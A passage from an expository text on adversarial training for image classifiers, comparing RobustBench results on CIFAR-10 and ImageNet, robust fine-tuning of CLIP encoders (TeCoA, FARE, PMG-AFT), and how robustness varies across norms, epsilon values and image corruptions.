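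Among networks trained without external or generated images, the best has a robust accuracy of 58.09%. The best with the original TRADES architecture, WideResNet-34-10, has 58.04%, five points above the 2019 figure. That gain reflects all the changes researchers made other than to the data and network size, including new losses, attacks, averaging and schedules.

In matched runs, TRADES usually beat PGD by one or two points. The original PGD and TRADES networks at the bottom of the table are nine points apart, but they were not matched. The switch to TRADES therefore probably accounts for one or two of the nearly 30 points between the original PGD network and the current leader.

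### ImageNet

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) also includes results for downloadable ImageNet models at the smaller l-infinity epsilon of 4/255. The table shows the top five in May 2026, with an older network for comparison. Swin is a type of transformer, ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and L stands for "large".

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (MIMIR) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
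| Swin-L (2023) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |

*MIMIR* (2023) adds a stage of adversarial training before the network learns to classify, in which it receives attacked images with parts hidden and learns to reconstruct what is missing. A penalty limits how much information about the attacked image the network's internal representation can keep. RobustBench's instructions for ImageNet use 5,000 test images, so MIMIR's lead of 0.12 points over the second entry is a difference of only six images. On the next smaller network, Swin-B, MIMIR trails the other method, with 55.90% against 56.16%.

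Model size has a clearer effect. When one group trained ConvNeXt networks in four sizes, robust accuracy rose with size, from 49.46% to 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%, and clean accuracy rose from 72.72% to 77.00%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) likewise links the strong ImageNet results to larger models, and the CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images. It also reports that a giant vision transformer trained on a web-scale image collection beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points. That would put the model at about 71%, but it is not among the downloadable models in the table.

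The table does not list the training loss or any extra data, so these results cannot settle which loss is better on ImageNet.

### The same choice in vision-language encoders

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and gives a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest description. Small perturbations fool CLIP as easily as other undefended classifiers. Methods for making its image encoder robust differ from each other in much the same way as the robust-optimisation loss and TRADES do.

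TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), trains the encoder to match each attacked image with the text for its correct label. This is the robust-optimisation loss, with the similarities between image and text as logits. Training this way on ImageNet raised accuracy under attack more than 31 points above CLIP's, averaged across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

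FARE, from *Robust CLIP* by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), uses no labels or texts. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original, the loss on an image *x* is:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

This resembles the TRADES penalty, except that the clean target is fixed instead of changing with the model. The attacker may choose δ = 0, so a small loss also keeps the clean embedding close to the original, and FARE needs no separate term for clean images.

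This can protect tasks that the training never covered. Suppose the original and attacked embeddings both have length one and are a distance *r* apart. The similarity to any text embedding of length one can then change by at most *r*, so if the best description's similarity exceeds the next by more than 2*r*, it stays in first place, whatever the descriptions are. However, FARE also preserves the original encoder's mistakes.

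In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE kept more of CLIP's performance on clean images than TeCoA did. They could also put the FARE encoder into LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, without retraining the rest of the system. TeCoA can move the embeddings further from those that such a system was trained on, because its loss only requires the correct label to score highest.

A later method, PMG-AFT (2024), combines the two ideas by training on the labels while keeping the outputs for attacked images close to those of the original model. The PMG-AFT paper reports average gains of about 5 points in robust accuracy and 9 in clean accuracy over earlier methods.

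### Other norms and other values of epsilon

A leaderboard score applies to one norm and one epsilon. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 architecture has a robust accuracy of 70.69% when trained and tested with an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255, and 84.97% when trained and tested with an l-2 epsilon of 0.5, which is an easier test.

Neither of these perturbation balls contains the other. The l-2 ball allows a change of 0.5 to a single colour value, about 16 times the l-infinity limit. The l-infinity ball allows changes with an l-2 length of up to 1.74. A model that withstands every change in the l-infinity ball is therefore guaranteed to withstand l-2 changes only up to a length of 0.031. Robustness throughout the l-2 ball guarantees robustness to l-infinity changes of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

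Models often do somewhat better than these guarantees, but their accuracy can still drop a lot. In *Auto-ART*, ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard had an average gap of 23.5 points between their usual robust accuracy and their worst case across several norms. This figure may be unreliable, because the paper lists one model with a score of 71.07% that belongs to another network, while RobustBench gives the listed model 63.35%.

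If only epsilon changes, true robust accuracy cannot fall as epsilon shrinks, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, but robustness is not guaranteed at values larger than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after epsilon passed 0.3, the training value. They also used a gradient-free attack to show that PGD greatly overestimated their MNIST networks' robustness to l-2 changes.

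Robustness to small perturbations carries over only partly to everyday image damage. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model had 74.4% accuracy, while the three trained against l-infinity attacks had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when accuracy is averaged over many kinds of damage. One l-infinity model reached 82.82% and its l-2 counterpart 88.23%, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary but smaller network. On ImageNet, an l-infinity model had 36.09% accuracy on damaged images, slightly below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

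Defenders can train against several norms at once. In 2019 Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter modified PGD to test the best move under each norm at every step and keep the one that raises the loss most. Their CIFAR-10 network had 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could choose among l-infinity, l-2 and l-1 perturbations, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.
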